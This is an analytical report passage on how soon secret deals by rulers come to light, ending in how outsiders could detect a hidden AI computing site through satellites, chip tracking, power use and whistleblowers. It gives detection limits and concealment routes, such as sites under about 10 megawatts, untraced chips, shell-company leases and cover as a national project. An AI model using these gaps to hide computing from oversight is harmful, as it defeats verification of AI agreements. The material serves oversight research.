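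Most collections mix old deals with new ones, which makes the error worse. If rulers had made ten deals in each of the past ten years, only about 41 of the 100 would have become public by now, and those would have taken about 3.4 years on average to do so.

It would be convenient to work backwards from the delays we can see to the yearly chance of exposure. Unfortunately, very different chances produce similar delays. These figures are for deals that all began ten years ago:

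| Yearly chance of exposure | Share exposed so far | Average delay among exposed deals | True average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 3.8 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 65% | 4.6 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 40% | 5.1 years | 20 years |
| 2% | 18% | 5.3 years | 50 years |

The true average delay is ten times as long in the last row as in the first, but the visible average differs by only a year and a half. A researcher who found an average delay of about five years therefore could not tell whether most deals had been exposed or hardly any. To find out, the researcher would need the share of deals exposed, which can't be calculated without a count of all the deals, including those still secret.

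Real deals also differ in their yearly chance of exposure. Suppose half of them involve many people and have a 20 per cent chance each year, while the other half involve two discreet men and have a 1 per cent chance. About 49 per cent of the deals would come out in the first ten years. After twenty years the figure would be 59 per cent, rather than the 74 per cent expected if exposure had continued at the same rate, because most of the deals still secret after ten years would be the discreet ones. The chance can also change during the life of a deal, for instance when a president falls or a partner goes unpaid.

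### Foreign bribery that ended in punishment

Collecting every case of a certain kind improves on a list of famous cases. The OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly rich countries, did this for the bribery of foreign officials and found 427 cases that had ended in a penalty between February 1999, when its convention against such bribery came into force, and June 2014. It counted each punished person or company as a separate case, so a single scheme can appear several times.

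Thirty-one per cent of the cases began when the company or person involved reported themselves to the authorities. Police, customs and similar agencies started 13 per cent, and requests for help between countries' investigators led to another 13 per cent. The press started 5 per cent, and whistleblowers who went directly to the authorities started only 2 per cent. The OECD could not establish how the authorities had found out in 29 per cent of cases.

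These figures understate how many cases insiders help expose. The OECD found that in 17 per cent of the cases companies reported themselves, a whistleblower had told the company about the bribery. Adding these cases to those that whistleblowers reported directly brings the whistleblowers' share of all cases to roughly 7 per cent. Companies more often discovered bribery through internal audits or while checking the books of a business they were buying.

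Banks' reports of suspicious transactions led to only six cases, while a tax audit and an embassy led to one each. Riggs had also reported Obiang's cash deposits, but no one recognised what they were.

Self-reporting is probably less common in bargains made by rulers of weak states than in the OECD's cases. Companies report themselves when they fear prosecution and expect a lighter penalty for confessing. A rebel army has no reason to confess to the American authorities, and a shell company like the one three traders bought for $1,500 has no internal auditors to find wrongdoing. Large firms dominate the OECD's cases, and only 4 per cent involved a company known to have fewer than 250 employees. Almost half the cases concerned officials in countries with high or very high levels of human development.

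The average time from the last criminal act to the penalty also rose, from two years for the single case in 1999 to 7.3 years for the 42 cases in 2013. The OECD suggested several reasons, including appeals, more sophisticated bribery and companies that were less willing to settle. Part of the rise may have occurred because the laws were new. In 2002, many countries had only recently made foreign bribery a crime, so their prosecutors could hardly have finished a ten-year-old case.

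This average measures the delay before punishment, which can be very different from the exposure delay. If a company bribed a minister from 1998 to 2006, a newspaper published the proof in 2007 and a court fined the company in 2013, the exposure delay would be nine years. The OECD would count seven, from the last bribe to the fine. It chose to start from the last criminal act partly because many countries' time limits for prosecution run from that date, and partly because it often did not know when an investigation had opened. In the Simandou case, nearly eight years passed between Cilins's arrest, when the evidence was becoming public, and Steinmetz's first conviction.

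Collecting every punished case keeps researchers from picking only the famous ones, but it leaves out bribery that nobody found or that prosecutors found too late to punish.

The number of punished cases depends heavily on which countries look for them. Newer OECD figures show that by the end of 2024 the convention's members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 members had never reported a penalty of any kind, though some of their companies have very likely bribed foreign officials. New criminal penalties against individuals fell from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to around 22 a year afterwards.

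The United States has been by far the most active enforcer. By mid-2014 it had punished people or companies over 128 separate schemes, compared with 26 for Germany, in second place. But in February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. The Justice Department resumed them in June under guidelines that favour cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American competitors.

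American investigators supplied much of the evidence about payments in Congo, Guinea, Mozambique and the Marshall Islands, so a lasting retreat from such investigations would probably leave more payments secret. Companies might also report themselves less often, since they have less reason to confess if they are unlikely to be caught.

### Loans that appear in later editions

Government debt offers a better way to measure delay, because the same official record is repeatedly revised and republished. Countries that owe money to the World Bank must report their public foreign debt to it, loan by loan, and the Bank publishes totals every year. If a government signs a loan in 2010 but doesn't report it until 2016, later editions will show a higher figure for 2010 than earlier ones did. The difference is the size of the hidden loan, and the date of the first edition with the higher figure shows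 roughly when the loan was reported.

Horn and colleagues made this comparison across 51 editions, covering up to 146 countries from 1970 to 2022. Governments had later added about $1 trillion of borrowing that earlier editions left out, more than 12 per cent of everything they borrowed. Upward revisions to a year's borrowing were four times as common as downward ones, whereas honest mistakes should roughly cancel out.

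Half of the hidden borrowing surfaced within four years, but the average delay was 7.6 years. About a fifth appeared at the first opportunity, two years after the loan, which may reflect only slow bookkeeping. About a tenth took more than 15 years. This spread is roughly what one would expect if some loans were easier to uncover than others. If every loan had had the same chance of surfacing each year, and half had surfaced by the fourth year, the average delay would have been about six years.

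The calculated delays are probably still too short, because they leave out loans that will surface later, such as one signed in 2015 and reported in 2035, and loans that no government will ever report. Horn and colleagues therefore call their total a lower bound.

Outside years of default, only about 7 per cent of countries a year revealed hidden debt worth at least 1 per cent of national output. This is a country's chance of making a large admission in a given year, so it can't be used as h in the formula, where h is the chance that one particular secret comes out.

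Some of the debt was not deliberately hidden, since a finance ministry may not know what a state railway has borrowed. But the revisions do seem to reflect deliberate concealment too. In 12 of 16 cases where the IMF had found that a government misreported its finances for reasons other than a lack of capacity, the World Bank later revised its figures upward. Governments also hid the most where institutions were weakest, and loans from other governments and private lenders went unreported much more often than bonds, which investors trade publicly.

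For an average country, newly revealed loans were about $200 million higher in the first year of an IMF programme, and also in a year in default. In a later version of the study, which uses 119 editions and goes back more than a century, Horn and colleagues found that nearly half of all government defaults coincided with large upward revisions.

Changes of government are a more doubtful cause of exposure. The World Bank's *The costs of hidden debt* (2026) examines seven revelations of hidden debt since 2005, including Mozambique's. Of the other six, audits under new governments exposed two, Ecuador's in 2018 and Senegal's in 2025, and reviews of IMF programmes exposed four, in the Dominican Republic, Türkiye, Pakistan and Zambia. Zambia's two loans came out about three years after the government signed them, and Pakistan's guarantees after about five years of under-reporting.

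In Senegal the audit revised the estimate of the central government's debt at the end of 2023 from 74 to 111 per cent of national output. *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics* (Kessler, 2025) reports that the IMF later put total public debt at 132 per cent for the end of 2024. Despite its size, the hidden debt came out only after the government changed.

Yet Horn and colleagues found no sign that revelations generally follow elections or changes of power. Senegal and Ecuador may be memorable exceptions. It is also possible that new governments expose their predecessors' debts in some countries and keep hiding debts in others, a difference that an average would not show. The result is a good reason not to expect every new president to disclose hidden debts.

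Hidden loans are easier to find than most secret deals that rulers make, because the lender keeps a copy of the contract and wants to be repaid, and the loan should appear on a World Bank form. No such form existed for Savimbi's diamonds. Four years is better treated as an optimistic estimate for payments of that kind.

### Frauds that came out when an auditor collapsed

To learn how many secrets stay hidden, researchers need an event that exposes a whole group of them. The collapse of the American accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after the Enron scandal of late 2001, was such an event. About a fifth of America's large listed companies had used it as their auditor, and all of them now needed a new one. The new auditors had a strong reason to look for frauds, because they might be blamed for any they missed. Journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices were also looking.

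*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so no company could have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny.

The reasoning assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. If fraud then came to light at 3% of former Andersen clients but 1% of other companies, ordinary scrutiny must have been exposing a third of the fraud.

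The actual ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that led to action by the American stock market regulator. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two most, because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of misconduct. Together they suggest that about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. The first measure rests on only 21 frauds, so much of the estimate's precision comes from the 168 corrected accounts, some of which may have involved no intent to deceive.

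The estimate would be too low if Andersen was a worse auditor with more dishonest clients. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not do significantly worse on any of them. Earlier research had found more manipulation of profits among clients of the firm's office in Houston, where Enron was based, but a separate comparison of companies in Texas found no difference.

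If the other assumption is wrong and the new auditors missed some frauds, ordinary scrutiny was finding less than a third of all frauds. The share would also be lower if the Enron scandal made every auditor more careful, because frauds at the other companies would then have come out more often than usual.

The new scrutiny might also have exposed frauds that would soon have come out anyway. If so, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds exposed than other companies over the next few years. The two groups did not differ significantly between 2004 and 2006, though the numbers were too small to rule out a modest difference.

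Probably less than a third of the secret deals made by presidents of weak states come out, because a large American company has outside auditors, a regulator and shareholders who can sue, while such a president may appoint his own auditor and jail journalists. Even if a third did come out within ten years, the formula would give a yearly chance of exposure of about 4 per cent and an average delay of 25 years. These figures assume that the American estimate applies to rulers, which nobody has established.

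A ruler's sudden fall could in principle serve the same purpose as Andersen's collapse, because his successors can open all his files at once. But rulers may fall because they are unusually corrupt, and a new government may investigate its predecessors much more readily than itself, as happened in Guinea.

### Towns chosen by lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has used public lotteries, held alongside the national lottery, to choose which municipalities to audit, so its audits don't depend on scandals. Municipalities of up to 500,000 people were eligible. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, report that 40 lotteries had led to 2,241 audits by February 2015, covering more than 22 billion reais of federal money.

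After each draw, the comptroller's office chooses at random which of the town's federally funded projects to inspect. It sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two to read the accounts, look at the building work and check whether people received the services. The auditors win their jobs in competitive examinations, earn good salaries and work in teams, which makes them harder to bribe. They can't investigate other projects on their own initiative, but if they see clear evidence of corruption they must tell the central office, which may order another inspection.

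In a random sample of the reports, auditors had found that 30 per cent of the money they examined had been diverted. A lottery chose the towns, so this figure does not depend on which mayors had quarrelled with their partners or attracted a reporter. None of the other studies comes closer to removing the selection effect.

The figure is a share of money, so it does not directly measure how many mayors were corrupt or how long they had been stealing. The audits covered only the previous three or four years of spending. They could also miss a bribe that left the accounts in order, for example if a builder did good work at a normal price and privately paid the mayor for the contract. Visiting auditors could more easily find common frauds such as fake receipts, invented companies and unfinished buildings.

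The lottery also allowed Avis and colleagues to measure how an audit affected later corruption. They found about 8 per cent less corruption in towns that had been audited before than in towns facing their first audit. An earlier audit also made legal action 20 per cent more likely. They tested whether mayors had only learned to hide their thefts better and found no support for it. Using a model, they attribute most of the improvement to fear of legal punishment.

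Brazil's federal government can send auditors into town halls chosen by lottery, but no higher authority can audit a president in this way. The nearest equivalent is an IMF programme, which reaches only governments that need the money enough to open their books. In 2001, President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea did not need it that much, as his oil income was growing.

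## What a hidden AI computing site would show

Anyone can look at a large building full of computers from above, even though a president's office can't be audited at random. To host an AI, a ruler would have to shelter machines that somebody had to buy, deliver, power and cool. Some of the people doing that work would have no part in the deal and might notice the site.

### What the machines need

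AI systems mostly run on specialised chips that do many calculations at once. Analysts compare sites' computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment uses roughly a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site has to remove.

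| What the site needs | Who could notice | What they might see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, dealers, customs officers | A large order from a buyer with no obvious use for it |
| Power | The electricity company, fuel suppliers | A heavy load that barely changes between day and night |
| Cooling | Satellite analysts, equipment suppliers, neighbours | Rows of fans or cooling towers, noise and heat |
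| Network links | Telephone and internet companies | A new connection and the amount of traffic on it |
| Staff | Relatives, recruiters, visa officers | Engineers and guards at a site with no known business |

Chips have the fewest suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. A manufacturer therefore knows who first buys its chips, but it can lose track of them once a dealer resells them.

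An electricity company can measure a load without knowing its purpose, as Thailand could with the fraud compounds it supplied across the border. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and Bitcoin mines draw steady power all night, as an AI site would. An AI site's internet traffic depends on the work it does. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that answering questions in text takes far less data than training one model across several sites. Light traffic therefore doesn't rule out an AI site, though heavy traffic may be a sign of one.

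In a weak state, many of these witnesses work for the ruler. The government may own the electricity company, and it employs the customs officers, so outsiders would probably have to rely more on foreign suppliers, satellite images and people who leave.

### Counting fans from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this nonprofit research institute finds AI data centres and estimates their capacity. The institute usually starts with a written clue, such as a company announcement, a news report or a building permit. For example, the *New York Times* alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

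A data centre can look like a warehouse, so researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from a European satellite are too coarse to show a fan, but they are taken often enough to show when the land was cleared and when the roof went on. To see the fans, Epoch AI buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

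The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use:

computers' power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Suppose analysts count ten cooling units that can each remove 1.2 megawatts of heat, or 12 megawatts in total. Dividing by an overhead of 1.2 gives 10 megawatts for the computers. Epoch AI normally assumes that a whole site needs 1.4 times as much power as its computers at full load, or 1.2 times if one of the largest cloud companies runs it. This site would therefore need 12 to 14 megawatts.

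Last, the researchers estimate computing capacity from the site's power. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 10 megawatts would run about 10,000 of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so the researchers need to know which chips the site uses. When they have no direct information, they infer this from the owner's known purchases and the site's opening date.

The choice of chip makes a large difference to how much computing a site gets from its power. Epoch AI estimates that the computers at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the 946 at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. But Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips, against 818,000 at New Carlisle. Analysts might not know who owned a secret site, and would then have to guess its chips from the date alone. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per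 watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, so an analyst who misjudged the chips' age by two years could misjudge the site's capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

The cooling estimates have held up well where Epoch AI could test them. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Where it had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. These were all American sites with owners and paperwork to check against, so errors at an undeclared site would probably be larger.

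### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier the figure was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database now lists 96 sites, whose computers can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total.

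The 46 per cent figure is not the chance that a secret site would appear on the map. Epoch AI begins with the largest sites, has looked mostly in the United States and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Much of the missing 54 per cent belongs to well-known companies that are hiding nothing. But a ruler who wanted secrecy would not issue the press releases and permits that Epoch AI usually starts from.

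Epoch AI acknowledges several blind spots. Sites below 100 megawatts attract less news, and many of them together could hold a significant amount of computing. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Even a perfect analysis of a building sometimes doesn't reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent computers from other firms under contracts that are often secret.

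That last gap would matter most in a hosting deal. If a president said a new building was a national computing centre for hospitals and universities, photographs of its cooling towers could not show whether this was true.

### Building sites, turbines and heat

Satellite images are more useful for exposing a false statement about a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested such images on two large data centres. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

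The first site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data centre. Images from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, show two fenced yards with vehicles and materials. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows bare ground where part of the building would stand, and the steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only around August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its press release would have thought the building was months further along than it was.

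The yards in the May image show how hard it is to find a site from scratch. They are easy to interpret now that Khazna has said what it built there, but at the time they could have belonged to a factory or to more of the housing going up next door.

The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken in March 2025 from a plane chartered by campaigners showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. By October a satellite image showed 12, within the 15 that the authorities had by then approved. The campaigners already knew where Colossus was and how many turbines to expect, whereas an undeclared site would have no permit to compare with the photographs.

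Ordinary photographs reveal little about whether a finished building is in use. Thermal images can help, because working computers give off heat. In January 2026 the British company SatVu published a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that the image showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were running and which were idle. SatVu sells such images, and it chose a large site whose location and purpose were already publicly known.

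A Bitcoin mine and an AI data centre of the same size also release similar amounts of heat, so an analyst would need to know about the chips to tell them apart. Repeated thermal images could still be useful, for example if they showed that a building stayed warm every night when the government said it was an empty warehouse.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of ways governments could verify an AI treaty. They gave their highest rating to ordinary and infrared satellite images, human sources and payment tracking, which they judged could be put into use in less than a year.

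A method gets a high rating if it faces no major technical obstacle, so a highly rated method could still miss most hidden sites. The ratings also assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of the ratings.

They would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips and most data centres contain no AI chips. Inspectors who found a suspicious building would still have to find out what chips it held. Tracking chips requires cooperation from manufacturers and governments, but it doesn't depend on recognising a data centre from above.

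*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to check compliance. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. These could eventually provide detailed evidence, but they need more research, and somebody has to install or activate them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. The paper calls whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready" because they need no new technology. It treats satellite images only as a supplement.

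A ruler who was secretly sheltering an AI operation would not let inspectors attach sensors to it, so whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services would be the most useful of the six methods at first. Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Much the same was true in the Simandou and Namibian cases. An intelligence service might keep its findings secret.

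### Why size matters

Satellite searches for data centres work well above about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base this threshold on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of those below.

Cooling explains much of the difference. The computers in a 10-megawatt site fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling them takes equipment normally found on a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, so its roof attracts no attention.

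Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a determined government might keep even a larger site hidden.

The number of candidate sites also rises steeply as the size falls. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures cover data centres of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and the numbers have probably grown since. A team checking one site a day would have needed about one to four years for those above 10 megawatts, and 27 to 82 years for all those above 0.1 megawatts.

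An investigator interested in one weak state would have a much shorter list, because such a country may have no other data centre above 10 megawatts. The problem would be false alarms. If a program examined 20,000 buildings, found the one hidden site and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would produce about 200 false alarms. Someone would then need power records, import papers or a local witness to identify the real site.

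The importance of a 10-megawatt size limit depends on what the AI operation does. Training a leading model takes a very large site, or several sites working together. Barnett pointed out that running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Most verification research concerns training, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. An operation that only ran a model trained elsewhere might fit in a site too small for satellites to pick out.

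Records of chip purchases don't have this lower limit, but they are incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million had gone to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would leave around a million unaccounted for. A site with 10,000 chips would need only 1 per cent of that million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in or who is renting it.

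### The chips that reached China

Smuggling is the best test so far of how well outsiders can track AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and prosecutors and reporters have been looking for violations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that the cases they had made public came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of the true total was 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

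Dividing the first number by the central estimate suggests outsiders had detected about 45 per cent of the smuggling. The share would be less than a fifth at the high end of the interval and practically all at the low end.

The 45 per cent should not be treated as a measurement, because Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling comes to light to estimate a total from known cases. Its central assumption was 25 per cent, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends heavily on this share. In a simplified calculation where 240,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, the total would be 960,000 if known cases made up 25 per cent of it, 300,000 if they made up 80 per cent, and 2.4 million if they made up 10 per cent. Calculating a detection rate from such a total would only return the assumed share.

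Epoch AI's actual model discounts each case separately, since most of the allegations remain unproved and some chips may never have arrived. It also makes a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers that reporters found in China by the likely sales of each. This gives about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the smuggling cases, and the model combines the two. The estimates roughly agree, which is some evidence that the total is of the right order of magnitude. But the dealers' sales are also uncertain, and the second estimate alone has an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

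Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the publicly alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a company that passed it on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap warrants questions, but the missing chips could be in storage or in an unlisted building. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China.

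The ratio therefore mostly reflects a few enormous schemes, and it measures chips rather than buyers. Investigators could uncover half of all smuggled chips by catching two large smugglers, even if they missed a hundred small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be about 1.5 per cent of the estimated Chinese total.

The trade in restricted chips is also unusually easy to investigate in China. Selling them is legal there, so dealers advertise, and reporters could find dozens and ask about their stock. One secret buyer in a small country would not create such a market. But a large order can look odd anywhere. Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia sent staff to inspect an installation after a Chinese appliance company placed a $120 million order. Epoch AI still lists the order as suspected smuggling.

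Most of this detection came after delivery. Catching a repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, which is one reason Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades. These discoveries help investigators reconstruct what happened, but by then the chips may have been running for a year or more.

### Bhutan's Bitcoin mines

Bhutan's Bitcoin mining is the nearest known precedent for a hidden state-backed computing site. Bitcoin miners use computers to compete at solving mathematical puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. Like an AI data centre, a mine needs specialised chips, a lot of electricity and constant cooling.

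Druk Holding and Investments, the Bhutanese government's investment company, owned the cryptocurrency mines. Its chief executive, Ujjwal Deep Dahal, later said mining began as early as 2018, according to The World's *A tiny Himalayan nation’s big crypto gamble* (2025). The public did not learn of the mining until years after it began.

The secret started to come out when two foreign digital-currency lenders, BlockFi and Celsius, went bankrupt and their customer records entered court files. *Forbes* read the records and reported in April 2023 that the Bhutanese company had borrowed millions of dollars in digital assets. Blockworks' *Bhutan’s Investment Arm Invested Millions in Crypto, According to Celsius Documents* describes deposits and withdrawals in several currencies, including withdrawals of $65 million.

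These bankruptcy files showed that the company traded digital currencies, but not that it mined them. Many Bhutanese worried that it had been speculating and had lost public money. The Bhutanese's *DHI confirms that it is mining Digital Assets* reports that the company responded by disclosing to a local newspaper that it had been running mines inside the country since Bitcoin cost around $5,000, and by saying that it had repaid its loans.

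In November 2023, *Forbes* identified what appeared to be four undisclosed Bitcoin mines in Bhutan, using satellite images and information from people who knew about the investments, according to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023). The images showed long rectangular units and cooling equipment among forested mountains, with power lines running from hydroelectric plants. One site was near a mountain pass with 108 memorial shrines, and another was on the grounds of a failed government project called Education City. Older images suggested that construction had begun in 2020.

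Exposure took about five years if mining started in 2018, or about three counting from the building work in 2020. Both dates could be right, since the company may have begun with a few machines in an existing building. Satellites had photographed the construction since 2020, but no one published an analysis of the images until the mining was already public. The images were most useful for locating and dating the sites afterwards.

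Imports were another sign, because a small economy cannot buy so many machines without it showing in the national accounts. The World Bank's *Bhutan Development Update* (2024) attributed a significant fall in Bhutan's foreign reserves to the mining investment. The IMF (2024) reported that the investment had helped widen the current account deficit, roughly the gap between what a country pays abroad and what it earns there, to around 30 per cent of national output. Both reports came after the company's admission. An economist who had seen only the trade figures might have noticed a surge in computer imports but would have had to guess the reason.

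The mines are also large compared with Bhutan's electricity supply. In 2026 the state-owned mines had a capacity of just under 500 megawatts, and The Bhutanese's *DHI Clarifies That It Retains More Than 10,000 Bitcoins* found that they used "a good chunk" of the country's domestic power. Bhutan's hydroelectric plants could then generate roughly 3,500 megawatts when the rivers were full, so the state's mines could use up to a seventh of that output. In winter, when the rivers run low and Bhutan imports electricity, a load of that size is much harder to overlook.

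A 10-megawatt site, by contrast, would use about 0.3 per cent of Bhutan's summer capacity. Most weak states have far less electricity to spare. If a country's grid supplied only 100 megawatts, the same site would take a tenth of it, and engineers who had to ration power between districts would know about the site, though they might not tell anyone. A site with its own generators would not strain the grid, but somebody would have to deliver the fuel.

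Bhutan's government invested in mining for itself, and there is no evidence of a capture arrangement in which an outside actor paid officials for protection. The company therefore had little to lose by admitting to the mining, and did so within weeks of the *Forbes* article. A ruler who had taken payment to protect an AI operation would have much stronger reasons to deny it.

Bitcoin also leaves a public record of every payment, which AI computing does not. In 2024 the analysis firm Arkham identified digital wallets belonging to Bhutan and matched the growth in mined coins to satellite images of construction, according to Bitcoin Magazine. But outsiders misread the record when the company later moved most of its coins to professional custodians, wrongly concluding that it had sold them and stopped mining. The IMF's *Bhutan* (2024) still called for more transparency about the operations more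 than a year after the company had confirmed them.

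## How soon an AI hosting arrangement would be exposed

If a ruler denied sheltering an AI operation, outsiders would have to work out that the site existed, who really used it and what the ruler received. How soon they could do so would depend partly on the operation's size.

### Three sizes of operation

Nobody has yet exposed an AI hosting arrangement, so these delays are rough judgements based on the historical cases.

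| Size | That the site exists | Who really uses it | What the ruler received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers under 1 megawatt | Known from the start, but unremarkable | Several years, if ever | Five years or more, if ever |
| A 10-megawatt site | One to three years | Two to five years | Five years or more, if ever |
| A campus above 100 megawatts | Before it opens | One to three years | Five years or more, if ever |

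An operation using less than 1 megawatt could run up to about 1,000 H100-equivalents in a building that someone else owns. Even a separate site can be small. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, and that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have the kind of air-conditioning they would need.

The owner of a rented building knows who signed the lease, but the tenant may be a shell company. The chips may also pass through several companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. An investigator has to identify every company in such a chain to learn who is using the machines.

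At this size the ruler might not provide a building. The favour could be a diplomatic passport, or a refusal to answer when foreign police ask who rents the servers. Namibia and Nigeria left questions from UN panels unanswered, and no one could tell from their silence alone whether anyone had paid for it.

Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding a 10-megawatt site, though the evidence for that threshold is thin. The program recognised every larger data centre in its sample and missed only four smaller ones, the biggest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The limit could therefore be anywhere between about 3 and 10 megawatts. Someone also has to look in the right country, and no reporter looked in Bhutan until the mining was already public.

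A campus above 100 megawatts would be very hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. They note that a military reactor could secretly supply that much power, but a weak state is unlikely to have one. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls data centres "costly to conceal" and notes that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. The ruler would do better to announce the campus as a national project. Many governments are using subsidies and quick permits to compete for data centres, so the project would not look strange.

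It would be harder to learn who used the campus. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, has its headquarters in a skyscraper overlooking Marina Bay (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but American authorities did not confirm a criminal investigation until 17 months later (Evertiq, 2026, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*). Megaspeed was not hiding its existence, and its supplier and the press had already noticed it.

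The last column is the same for all three sizes because a photograph of a larger building reveals no more about a payment. The five-year figure comes from the historical cases. Other governments could act sooner, since it matters more to them who is using the chips than what the president received in return.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI computing a far more capable state could hide. *additional research for plan a* quotes its view that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before an international deal, could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without the United States having unambiguous evidence of it. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records. If they missed 1.5 per cent of today's roughly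 20 million advanced chips, about 300,000 would remain, enough for about thirty 10-megawatt sites. Both estimates assume a determined search by powerful governments, and the group stresses its uncertainty about secret projects.

### A worked illustration

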